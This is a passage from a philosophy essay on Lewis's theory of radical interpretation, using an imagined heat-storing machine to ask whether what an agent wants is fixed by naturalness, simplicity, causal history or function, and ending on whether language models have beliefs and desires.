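The heat-storing machine was pursuing energy divided by the square root of temperature, but a charitable interpreter would probably have said that it wanted entropy. One reason is that the quantity it was pursuing looks contrived. Lewis thought that a content's being contrived counts against attributing it, and that the difference between contrived properties and others is real.

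### Natural properties

For Lewis, any collection of possible things, however random, corresponds to a property. Being an electron is a property, and so is being either an electron or a left shoe. Two electrons resemble each other, but an electron and a left shoe share the second property without any resemblance. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis expected physics to discover the most natural properties, with mass and charge as likely examples. Stalnaker thinks this commits Lewis only to rejecting the extreme view that, apart from our theories, no way of grouping things is more artificial than any other.

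The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example of an unnatural property. In one version, a thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every observed emerald is both green and grue. But people expect the next one to be green, and Lewis thought an interpreter should presume that their beliefs are about green, not grue.

Lewis applied the presumption against contrived contents to desires too. Elliott repeats his example of a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday, this desire would lead him to act just as an ordinary desire for a long life would. Suppose he would keep taking his heart pills even if he found a birth certificate showing he was born on a Monday. To keep the odd interpretation, we would have to add that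 he would then expect the pills to give him an even number of weeks. Further tests might count against attributing this belief to him, but some odd interpretations will survive every test. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, describes Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it, and believes that the waiter has brought it. Nothing she could see or do would count against this interpretation. If naturalness matters, we can reject it because ordinary soup is a less contrived thing to want.

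### Measuring it

A simple way to measure how natural a property is would be to define it using only perfectly natural properties and see how long the definition is. Drobňák (2017) describes this as part of the standard interpretation of Lewis. In a letter that Schwarz quotes in *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis said he was "fine" with explaining lesser degrees of naturalness by definability. He had left this out of his published account because he had no theory of what makes one definition simpler than another.

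The restriction to perfectly natural properties is essential because anyone who is free to choose the starting vocabulary can make any property simple by inventing a word for it. For example, a thing is "bleen" if it is blue and somebody has observed it, or green and nobody has. Somebody who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "grue if observed and bleen if not", which is as long as our definition of "grue".

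Even with the right vocabulary, preferring contents with short definitions doesn't rule out every perverse interpretation. Spiteful Karl's desire that the strangers go hungry is no harder to define than kind Karl's desire that they eat. Schwarz makes a similar point about Lewis's saucer of mud, which is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. In both cases we object that the desire makes no sense, not that it is unnatural.

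It is also unclear what has to be natural. Lewis's credences and utilities are assigned to whole worlds, and Schwarz complains that Lewis said very little about how the naturalness of a property should constrain them. An obvious proposal for the machine is to find the quantity that its utility rises with and measure that quantity's definition. Most people's utilities depend on too many things for this to be easy.

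### How much did Lewis need it?

Much of the dispute about naturalness concerns language. Hilary Putnam had argued that we can make any consistent theory true by interpreting its words suitably, so our best total theory could not turn out to be false. Lewis replied that an interpretation must also give the words fairly natural things to stand for. Putnam expected such a reply, and objected that this requirement would be just one more piece of theory, whose words we could also reinterpret. Lewis answered that an interpretation must satisfy the requirement itself, not merely make the sentence stating it true. Stalnaker finds this answer wholly persuasive, but doubts that it can be turned into an account of thought that doesn't treat thought as a kind of language.

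Many readers have taken from this reply the theory that a word means the most natural property that more or less fits its use. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams gives naturalness a central role in Lewis's work on language from the 1980s onwards. In *Against Magnetism* (2013), Schwarz denies that Lewis ever held this theory. He argues that Lewis was only answering Putnam on Putnam's own terms, and that on Lewis's real view words get their meanings from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe and intend. The best evidence against Schwarz, as he admits, is a 1993 footnote in which Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

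Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, takes an intermediate position, on which naturalness affects meaning only because it affects what it is rational to believe. After seeing many green emeralds, we have enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not enough to believe that they are all grue. So it is uncharitable to ascribe the second belief to anyone, and therefore wrong to interpret their words as expressing it.

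Weatherson uses this account to answer an objection that Williams raised in 2007. If meaning were just use plus naturalness, our sentences might all turn out to be true statements about some mathematical structure, since mathematical structures can be very natural. Weatherson replies that what people do when they hear the sentences would make no sense on such an interpretation. He once heard the mayor of New York say that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated because of a hurricane, and left with his family, including an infant. A remark about mathematics would have given him no reason to go to so much trouble.

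Weatherson also distinguishes two kinds of naturalness that Lewis had treated as one. Metaphysically natural properties make things really similar and appear in the laws of physics. Epistemically natural properties are easy to generalise about from a few examples. Colours are much more natural in the epistemic sense than in the metaphysical sense. The two kinds also differ for properties about whole worlds. Everything in a world where all emeralds are green, including teapots and galaxies, shares the property of being in such a world, so that property doesn't mark much of a similarity. Weatherson thinks only epistemic naturalness matters to interpretation.

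This seems right about beliefs, but it is harder to apply to basic desires. Epistemic naturalness depends on how much evidence a belief needs, and nobody needs evidence to want a long life for its own sake. So something else must be wrong with the desire about Mondays. Weatherson could call it unreasonable, as Lewis did, but we would then need to explain what makes contrived desires unreasonable.

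Schwarz and Elliott both accept that Lewis used naturalness in his theory of belief and desire, but they don't think much depends on it. Elliott lists three kinds of presumption in Lewis: about which basic desires people have, about which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence, and about which contents are too gerrymandered to believe or desire. Only the third directly concerns naturalness, and Elliott considers it mostly a distraction. Schwarz suspects the other two could make the third unnecessary. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even stranger than a desire for mud, so we can reject it without measuring any definitions.

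Schwarz may well be right about human beings, because we have a good idea of what people tend to want. We know much less about what a new kind of machine is likely to want. If we could measure naturalness without knowing what kind of machine we were interpreting, it would be more useful for interpreting the machine than it is for interpreting Karl or Mary.

### Energy, entropy and the meter

On Lewis's view, a property's naturalness does not change when an agent changes its model, but its simplicity does if we measure it in the agent's own vocabulary. The jade collector used to have a single word for what she wanted, but now that she knows of the two minerals she has to define it as "jadeite or nephrite". If we preferred desires that are simple in her current vocabulary, we would have reason to say that she used to want jade and now wants only one of the minerals, even though her collecting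 had not changed. For Lewis, jade was a mixed kind all along, so her discovery makes it no less eligible, and if she goes on buying both minerals as readily as before, she still wants jade.

Simplicity in the machine's old or new vocabulary doesn't settle whether it wanted energy or entropy. The old vocabulary had one term, "caloric", where physics has several, and the new one has separate, equally simple terms for energy, entropy and the meter reading.

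Lewis would start from the basic terms of physics instead. The meter reading then ranks as the least natural, because defining it would require saying what a meter is, and meters are complicated artefacts. (It would rank as the most natural if the basic terms described sensory inputs.) Energy and entropy are closer to the basic terms of physics. The table shows how to define energy, entropy and the machine's own quantity from three different pairs of basic terms. E is the energy added to a tank that stays at temperature T, and S is the entropy added.

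| Basic terms | Energy added | Entropy added | The machine's own quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and T | E | E / T | E / √T |
| E and S | E | S | √(E × S) |
| S and T | S × T | S | S × √T |

Energy is simpler than entropy in the first row, the two tie in the second, and entropy is simpler in the third. The contrived quantity is never the simplest of the three, but it would be if we took it as basic, as the machine's own program might.

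To choose between the rows, we need to know which quantities are basic. Energy has the better claim because it appears directly in the fundamental laws. In statistical physics, the entropy of a tank depends on how many arrangements of its particles would look the same at the scale of the tank, so the definition of entropy has to mention that scale. This gives energy a modest advantage, which could matter if the machine would stop working whenever energy and entropy conflicted, so that none of its dispositions favoured either. But if the machine takes B and there is no reason to think it misjudges the temperatures, energy's greater naturalness can't make it true that the machine wants energy.

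Some accounts of naturalness don't start from physics. Weatherson suggests that epistemic naturalness might depend on how human beings generalise, and one alternative Williams discusses, "parochial eligibility", would replace physics with a more local starting point. An interpreter using either account would have to decide whose habits or concepts to use. Replacing the machine's model could change which desires were eligible if the interpreter used the machine's own concepts or habits, while using ours would make the machine's quantity count as contrived just because we have no word for it.

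### A simplicity prior does not separate goals from planning

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a result against the idea that an interpreter could get further by looking for the simplest complete account of the agent, including how it makes decisions as well as what it wants. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores what the agent might do or bring about, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy π specifies what the agent would do in every situation. The interpreter knows the agent's policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it.

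Suppose the machine always takes the tank that gains the most energy. At least four pairs would produce that policy.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the tank with the highest score | Energy added |
| Takes the tank with the lowest score | Minus the energy added |
| Takes the tank that gains the most energy, whatever the scores | 0 for everything |
| Does whatever scores highest at that moment | 1 for taking the tank that gains the most energy, 0 for anything else |

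Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. The proof has two steps. First, if we already have a program for any pair that produces π, we need only a short addition to run the planner on the reward function and get π itself:

$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$

Secondly, if we have a program for π, we need only a short addition to write down a degenerate pair, such as the third or fourth in the table:

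$K(p_{\text{deg}},R_{\text{deg}}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$

Together these imply that a degenerate pair is at most c₁ + c₂ longer than the simplest pair. The constants depend on the programming language, not the agent, so the proof assumes a language in which both additions are short. It also assumes that any planner is allowed.

A difference of c₁ + c₂ is tiny for an agent as complicated as a person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the pair we would accept for a person is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to separate her mistakes from her preferences, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. They conclude that an interpreter needs assumptions about what people value or how they reason. For something as simple as the machine, however, the constants could be as large as the programs themselves, so the theorem doesn't rule out that simplicity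 favours the first pair.

Lewis already makes one such assumption by requiring agents to be more or less rational, which rules out a planner that picks the option with the lowest score. But he leaves beliefs open, and a similar argument seems to apply to them. We can turn a program that specifies kind Karl's credences and utilities into one for spiteful Karl by adding an instruction to swap the relevant worlds. If that instruction is short, spiteful Karl is hardly more complex than kind Karl. Simplicity would then give us only a weak reason to prefer the kind interpretation, and we would have to rely mostly on charity.

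In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn planners from behaviour. They too had to assume something further, either that the rewards were known for some tasks or that the planner was close to optimal. Their results were mixed.

### Variables that survive translation

A different approach is to ask which parts of an old model are sure to have counterparts in a new one. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) give conditions for this in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed, such as caloric in the machine's old model. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to all observations but may explain them with different latents.

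Suppose we take two large samples of water from opposite ends of a tank that has settled to an even temperature. Either sample alone determines the temperature almost exactly. Once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about one sample from the motion of the molecules in the other. A latent variable, such as the temperature here, is a natural latent when each part of the observations determines it and the parts are independent given it.

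Let X₁ and X₂ be the two samples. Suppose that either sample alone determines the first agent's latent A, and that the samples are independent given the second agent's latent B. Then B determines A. To see why, suppose that once we know B, A could still be high or low with probability 0.5 each. We could work out A from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and because the samples are independent given B, the two answers would disagree half the time. But both answers are the value of A, so they can never disagree, and B must therefore determine A. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents can translate in either direction.

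Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met, and that without further assumptions no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. Their result guarantees that a map exists for latents that meet the conditions, whereas de Blanc had to search for a map between two models with no guarantee that it would be a good one.

It would not show what the machine wants. At 300 K, the energy added determines the entropy added and vice versa, so the two carry the same information. The conditions concern only what information a variable carries, so if one of the two meets them, the other does too. For the same reason, the conditions can't distinguish wanting more energy from wanting less.

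The two agents must also agree about what they will observe. The machine's old and new models made the same predictions about tanks at 300 K, but they may well make different predictions about A, B and C, the tanks that would show what the machine wants. An agent may also want something that isn't a natural latent in any model. A widow may want the ring her husband gave her and not a perfect copy, although no part of either ring shows which is which. If she revised her model of the world, we could translate its natural latents exactly and still have nothing that matched what she wanted.

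### Weighing fit, charity and naturalness

If we rank interpretations separately by fit, charity and naturalness, we still have to combine the rankings. In *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, Hattiangadi (2020) treats the criteria as voters in an election and argues that there is no acceptable way to combine their rankings. Here is how three interpretations of the machine might rank on each criterion.

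| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | It wants entropy | It wants to supply a hospital | It wants energy |
| Charity | It wants to supply a hospital | It wants energy | It wants entropy |
| Naturalness | It wants energy | It wants entropy | It wants to supply a hospital |

Entropy beats the hospital, the hospital beats energy, and energy beats entropy, each by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no winner.

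Other ways of voting do no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) covers the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking meets four conditions we might want it to meet. The procedure should work whatever the individual rankings are, and it should put one option above another if every voter does. The order of two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two, and no single voter should get their way every time. Hattiangadi argues that this theorem or a variant of it applies to interpretation. She concludes that radical interpretation is impossible, and that Lewis's argument that the physical facts determine the mental ones therefore fails. In an earlier seminar abstract, she gave the intuitive reason that criteria like charity and naturalness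 are incomparable and so can't be traded off against each other.

Elliott objects to a version of this argument in which one voter judges interpretations only by whether Karl's beliefs suit his evidence, and another only by whether his desires explain his behaviour. Neither voter considers what Karl would have done if he had seen a clear sky, although Lewis's principle of fit depends on it. Elliott replies that evidence and behaviour have to be judged together, as parts of fit. He accepts that fit and the other presumptions could be treated as separate voters, as long as fit comes first and the others are used mainly to choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

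In Arrow's terms, this makes fit a dictator, a criterion that always prevails over the others. A dictator is objectionable in an election because the other voters' wishes matter too. That reason doesn't apply to criteria such as charity and naturalness, so it is hard to see why one criterion shouldn't always prevail. If fit always prevails, the machine in the table wants entropy.

Fit can't have absolute priority, though. Suppose a loose wire makes the machine take the wrong tank whenever a lorry passes. A desire for energy except when lorries pass, and then for whichever tank the loose wire makes it take, would fit its behaviour better than a plain desire for energy. Nobody would accept that interpretation, so some small gains in fit must be worth less than a large gain in charity or naturalness. Elliott can say that fit concerns what a state typically does and that the effects of a loose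 wire aren't typical. But someone then has to decide how many exceptions to allow, which looks like the kind of trade-off Hattiangadi had in mind.

Arrow also assumed that voters report only an order, and not how much better one option is than another. Knowing how much better might help, but the criteria could be measurable on different types of scale. We might be able to count the symbols in a definition, but say only that one desire makes more sense than another. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, count belief and desire, as Lewis understood them, among the many concepts that depend on several such dimensions. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that we can't combine measurements of different types into an overall ranking. Hedden and Nebel answer that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement. They don't recommend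 a particular way to combine the dimensions, so even if they are right, an interpreter still has to find one.

Elliott's reply also leaves two criteria, charity and naturalness, to break ties, and Arrow's theorem applies even with only two voters. Weatherson's view would avoid this problem because he makes naturalness part of being reasonable, which leaves only one tie-breaker. Alternatively, Lewis could give up the demand for a complete ranking. If energy and entropy fitted the machine equally well, charity favoured one and naturalness the other, and nothing determined which criterion mattered more, he could say that it was indeterminate which the machine wanted.

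## History and reference as other ways to fix content

After weighing fit, charity and naturalness, an interpreter may still find no fact about whether the heat-storing machine wanted energy or entropy. Many philosophers think that what a state is about depends at least partly on what has caused it, on why evolution or a designer kept it, or on what has rewarded the agent for acting on it. If they are right, we might discover what the machine wanted from its past, without asking which of A, B and C it would take.

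### Stalnaker's case for outside causes

Stalnaker thinks that Lewis's theory needs causal connections with the world outside the agent. Karl's dispositions contain no predicates to match with natural properties, so it is unclear how naturalness could rule out perverse interpretations of them. But Lewis also wrote in 1994 that perception keeps giving us new, mostly true beliefs about our surroundings. Stalnaker suggests that if the causes of a state help to determine its content, they may provide the constraint needed to rule out perverse interpretations.

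Considering what has caused an agent's states would help rule out some of the perverse interpretations. If distant stars regularly cause a certain state in Karl, we can say that the state is about stars, even though he would behave the same way in a world containing nothing but a copy of his bubble. And if a tank at 400 K causes the machine's estimate of that tank's temperature, we have a reason besides charity to deny that the machine thinks every tank is at 300 K.

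Lewis resisted this because he wanted narrow content, which depends only on what the agent is like inside. He thought it clear that Swampman, a physical duplicate of a man formed by chance, would share the man's beliefs despite having no history. Stalnaker replies that we can treat Swampman as one of us by courtesy. He also sees little reason to insist on narrow content once Lewis has let a state's content depend on what that state typically does in members of the agent's kind.

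Another of Stalnaker's objections concerns changes of belief. In answering Putnam, Lewis interpreted all the words of a theory together, so as to make as much of it true as possible. Each word's meaning then depends on the whole theory, so changing one claim can change what nearly every sentence expresses. If desires worked like this, even a small revision to the machine's beliefs would give it new desires. By contrast, if we swap the Melbourne suburbs of Fitzroy and Collingwood on a map, most of what the map represents stays the same.

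Stalnaker accepts that an account based on Karl's dispositions need not have this consequence. The objection therefore matters only if Lewis needed his answer to Putnam to serve as a theory of thought, and Schwarz denies that he did.

### Newton's "mass"

Causes don't always give a word a single referent. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" had two candidate referents and that nothing determined which was the right one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's view is that such a word partially refers to both.

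Relativity distinguishes a body's proper mass, which is the same at every speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. If m is the proper mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, then

$m_{\text{rel}} = \dfrac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$

A lump with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg when it moves at 0.6c. At 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion. Newtonians never dealt with bodies fast enough for the difference to matter.

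To apply Field's definition of truth, we give "mass" one of its two partial referents throughout a sentence, then the other. The sentence is true if it is true both times, false if it is false both times, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies at rest, the one with more mass needs more force to get the same acceleration | True | True | True |
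| A body loses half its mass when it starts to move | False | False | False |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Neither |
| The last two claims are both true | False | False | False |

Newton's physics contained both of those claims. Taken together they are false, although neither is false by itself.

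Thomas Kuhn held that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a term can keep its referent through a large change of theory if no rival candidate lies nearby. Similarly, if coins weigh about 5 g each and a bag of them weighs 51 g, we conclude that it holds ten, because it can't hold 10.2. Kuhn's example fails if the candidates for "mass" are that widely spaced, but relativity provides two that almost coincide at ordinary speeds, so Field's description seems better here.

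Suppose a collector who believes Newtonian physics wants as much mass as she can get. She learns about relativity and then has to choose between a 1.1 kg lump at rest and a 1 kg lump moving at 0.6c. The first has more proper mass and the second has more relativistic mass. If only the causes of her old desire determine its content, there is no fact about which lump has more of what she wanted, and learning relativity does not create one. Lewis would also count what she was disposed to choose after learning relativity. If she would take the moving lump, and her basic desires don't change, then on his view she wanted relativistic mass all along. If she has no such disposition, Lewis could say, much as Field would, that she wants only what both interpretations agree on.

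### What "caloric" picked out

Suppose a chemist mixes hot and cold water and says that caloric has moved from the hot water to the cold without loss or gain. The claim is true if "caloric" refers to energy but false if it refers to entropy, as with the tank in direct contact with a hot source.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot, however, thought caloric drove a steam engine by falling from a hot place to a cold one, with none of it used up. In an ideal engine this is true of entropy but not of energy, so Callendar (1910), in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*, identified Carnot's caloric with entropy. Both uses of the word lasted a long time. According to *Age of Invention Counting Caloric*, British engineers such as Isambard Kingdom Brunel were still talking about caloric in the 1850s.

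A simple causal theory would say that "caloric" refers to whatever caused the warming that chemists introduced the word to explain. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that critics think this makes reference too easy, since there is nearly always some cause. The philosopher Stathis Psillos therefore adds a descriptive condition, which Rivat (2025) sets out in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*. The referent must also fit the core description that the theory uses to explain the phenomena, and that description must capture properties the explanation needs.

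Psillos concludes that "caloric" referred to nothing, but thinks the successful laws of heat did not depend on the existence of a fluid. Hasok Chang objects that they often did. Caloric theorists explained why heated bodies expand, for instance, by saying that particles of caloric repel one another. Part of the dispute is historical, and Cañas compares rival readings of what Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier said about whether heat is material.

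Rivat argues that even Psillos's conditions can leave several candidates for what a term refers to. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies fall. That might be a property of things near the ground, a force between masses or the curvature of space-time. Rivat would restrict the candidates to things we can specify within the range where the theory predicts accurately. The machine's caloric model was accurate for tanks at 300 K, but we can specify both energy and entropy within that range, so the restriction does not help us choose between them.

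We also can't decide this by checking which words scientists kept. Physicists kept "mass" and dropped "caloric", but Myrvold (2019) warns in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this* that keeping a word can hide a radical change of theory, and dropping one can hide continuity between theories.

An account based on history might give any of three answers about a machine that wanted caloric. If mixing water shaped its use of the caloric variable, it wanted energy and should now take A. If engines shaped it, it wanted entropy and should take B. If the variable had to stand for a fluid, it wanted something that does not exist. On Lewis's theory, this history matters only through the dispositions it produced, so two machines of the same kind with the same dispositions want the same thing, even if one learned from mixing water and the other from engines.

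### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson (1982) imagined islanders whose later use of a word depends on an accident. Jackman (1999) develops the example in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On the island, all birds fly and nothing else does. Edwin, an islander, uses the word "ave" for birds, and believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he will call it an ave, and when it lands he will conclude that some aves are not alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he will say that it is not an ave, and when it takes off he will conclude that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he will think he is using the word as he always did.

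Everything that had caused him to say "ave" until then was both a bird and a flying thing, so past causes do not settle what he meant. Jackman proposes that later use can settle it. Something similar happened with "Grant's zebra", a name that naturalists gave to a Kenyan zebra around 1820. If they had explored in a different order, they would probably have applied the name to the whole species. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true of the Kenyan animals, but it would then have been false, because the species includes the zebras in Zimbabwe, which do not have striped feet.

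Jackman denies that this involves backward causation. He holds that later use does not cause the earlier meaning but helps settle it as part of the same practice, much as Clinton's victory in 1996 made a 1995 prediction of it true. The meaning it helps settle must also preserve enough of what speakers already firmly believed. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005), Jackman responds to critics who objected that the view conflicts with ordinary practice. He argues that they confused how people actually ascribe meanings with what people believe about meaning.

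Suppose Edwin wants an ave. On Jackman's view, if he first sees the aeroplane flying, he wanted a flying thing all along, and an aeroplane would satisfy his desire. A physically identical islander who first sees it on the ground wanted a bird. Lewis would have to say that the two wanted the same thing before either saw an aeroplane, because they had the same dispositions. He could say that there was no fact about whether they wanted a bird or a flying thing, or that seeing the aeroplane changed their desires, as with the machine whose choice depended on the order of its evidence.

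Either answer seems better for desires than Jackman's. When Edwin sets a trap on Monday, his desire is supposed to explain why. What he sees on Friday can affect how we later describe that desire, but it can't have helped make him set the trap.

### A coin machine in Panama

Content might also change when nothing inside the agent does. Dennett describes an American vending machine that goes into a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. The machine can't distinguish the two coins.

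Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Dennett says that what the machine's state Q means depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then Q correctly registers a quarter-balboa from the first coin, and American quarters now count as slugs. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but it will acquire the new function as soon as someone sees that it is useful and starts using it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q really means, and he takes the same view of human thoughts. Jerry Fodor and John Searle think that people's thoughts, unlike the states of such a machine, have their meanings independently of how anyone interprets them.

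Suppose the machine is sophisticated enough to want the coins it collects. On an account based on selection, it wanted quarters in the United States and wants quarter-balboas in Panama, so it has gained a new desire without revising its model. Selection can also keep a desire fixed when the model is revised. The heat-storing machine would go on wanting what its makers selected it for until somebody selected it for something else.

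Lewis's theory doesn't give either result as easily. The vending machine treats the two coins alike in both countries, so the best interpretation may be that it wants coins of a certain weight, size and metal. Flying the machine from one country to the other changes this interpretation only if it also changes which other machines belong to the machine's kind.

### Success, function and reward

The examples so far mostly concern words or detectors, but some philosophers have also explained desire directly, by what it does or by what has rewarded the agent.

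According to success semantics, which goes back to Ramsey, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will succeed. If a woman wants coffee and walks to a café because she believes it is open, her walk will succeed if it is open. But success is getting what one wants, so the theory also needs an account of what desires are about. J. T. Whyte proposed that a desire's satisfaction condition is what normally ends the desire and makes the agent more likely to act in the same way next time. The second condition is needed because a punch in the stomach can also end a desire for an apple, but it does not make the agent more likely to repeat the action that led to it.

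Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains content by function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, a desire's function is to help bring about the condition it is a desire for. Millikan allows new states to get their functions from older mechanisms, so the theory can also cover desires that nobody has had before. Even if a chameleon's skin shows a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, the pattern's function is to match the background. If the factory kept the machine's routine for revising its model because the routine carried old aims over, a state that the routine produces could inherit the old aim in the same way.

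In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to have a basic desire for something is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it drives a particular kind of learning. In people, he says, the learning signal is the release of dopamine. Pleasure and a tendency to act usually accompany a desire, but on his view neither is essential.

If the machine's new entropy variable drives its learning signal, Schroeder's theory implies that the machine now wants entropy, whatever it wanted before. The theory can't be used to determine whether the old variable represented energy, entropy or caloric, because it takes for granted what the agent's states represent. It can also conflict with Lewis's theory, since the variable that drives learning need not be the one that guides choice.

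### Rewards that came together

The main objection to using history to fix content is that the candidates for what a belief or desire is about usually occurred together in the past. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies. Catching flies helped its ancestors survive, but so did catching small dark moving things. Whenever the heat-storing machine filled a tank at 300 K, it added energy, added entropy and moved the meter, and any of these might have ended its desire or earned its reward. The same problem can arise for an AI system if its training rewarded two things that always occurred together.

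Defenders can reply that two things may occur together without both explaining why a trait survived. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober describes a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they are all green, but they get there because they are small. Millikan applies a similar test to the frog by asking what the system that uses the frog's signal needs. The stomach needs food, so the signal is about food.

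This test might also separate energy from entropy. Suppose the factory kept the machine's program because its tanks warmed a greenhouse. A tank that had gained less energy but the same entropy would have warmed the greenhouse less, so we can say that the factory selected the program for storing energy, even though the tanks always gained entropy too. We would need a further reason to say that the machine wanted energy in its tanks and not a warm greenhouse. The test would not help if the factory had judged its programs only by a total of "caloric stored".

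We may have to leave some ties between interpretations unresolved. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. "Caloric" in the machine's model could be an exception.

Even when history settles what an agent desires, the answer may differ from Lewis's. Suppose the machine selected for warming the greenhouse learns the new physics from evidence and takes B every time, although it knows that A would add more energy. Millikan could say that it still wants energy and that its desire is failing to perform its function. She points out that something can have a function it usually fails to perform, since most sperm never fertilize an egg. But it would be strange to say that the machine wants energy when it knowingly turns down the tank with more of it and would gain nothing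 else it wanted by doing so. Lewis's answer, that it wants entropy, explains why it chooses B, while the history explains only why the factory kept the program.

Stalnaker's proposal uses causal connections within an account that still makes sense of the agent's behaviour, so we don't have to choose between the two. The causes of the machine's temperature estimates help to establish what it believes about the tanks. Given those beliefs, its preference for B is evidence that it desires entropy.

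## AI systems whose beliefs are changed

The heat-storing machine is imaginary, but developers can already change what a language model appears to believe and then watch what it does. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people or other programs rate highly. A chatbot writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text.

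We can only ask what such a system wants after its beliefs change if it has beliefs and desires in the first place.

### Can we interpret a language model at all?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes an interpretationist test that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed in 2025. On this test, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. An interpreter who used only this test couldn't choose between kind Karl and spiteful Karl, since both suppositions predict the same actions. The test would still rule out many systems, because no set of beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour well enough.

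The easiest systems to interpret are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a description of a character. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Interpretationists can attribute this desire to the agent because it makes sense of what the agent does. They would have no reason to do so if the agent ignored that line of its description. But if the agent learned that its town celebrates Valentine's Day in March, we could not tell from the description whether it wanted a party on 14 February.

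Chatbots without such descriptions are harder to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that the models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to work out the state of the board from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when researchers changed the activations from a pattern for a black tile to one for a white tile, the model's moves suited a white tile better.

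Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. A plain language model only produces text, which doesn't seem well suited to complex action, and its text may be too unstable for us to explain it as promoting goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. The worry about complex action is weaker when a model's text operates tools or runs as code. The worry about instability remains, because a model that switches between opposite aims for no reason we can find is hard to interpret even if it has tools.

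Some philosophers argue that a model's sentences mean nothing because it has no intention to communicate. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this argument assumes something sceptical about the model's psychology. They also separate the question of whether a speaker has a mind from the question of whether her sentences mean anything, since somebody who pronounces French sentences phonetically has a mind either way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, but they also argue that this can't explain every case. If a model's words had only inherited meaning, the sentence "I want to help" would be no more evidence of the model's desires than a novel is of the desires of the library that holds it. An interpreter who follows Lewis can at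 first leave open how the sentence gets its meaning, if it has any, and treat it as one more piece of behaviour.

### Reading a model's states

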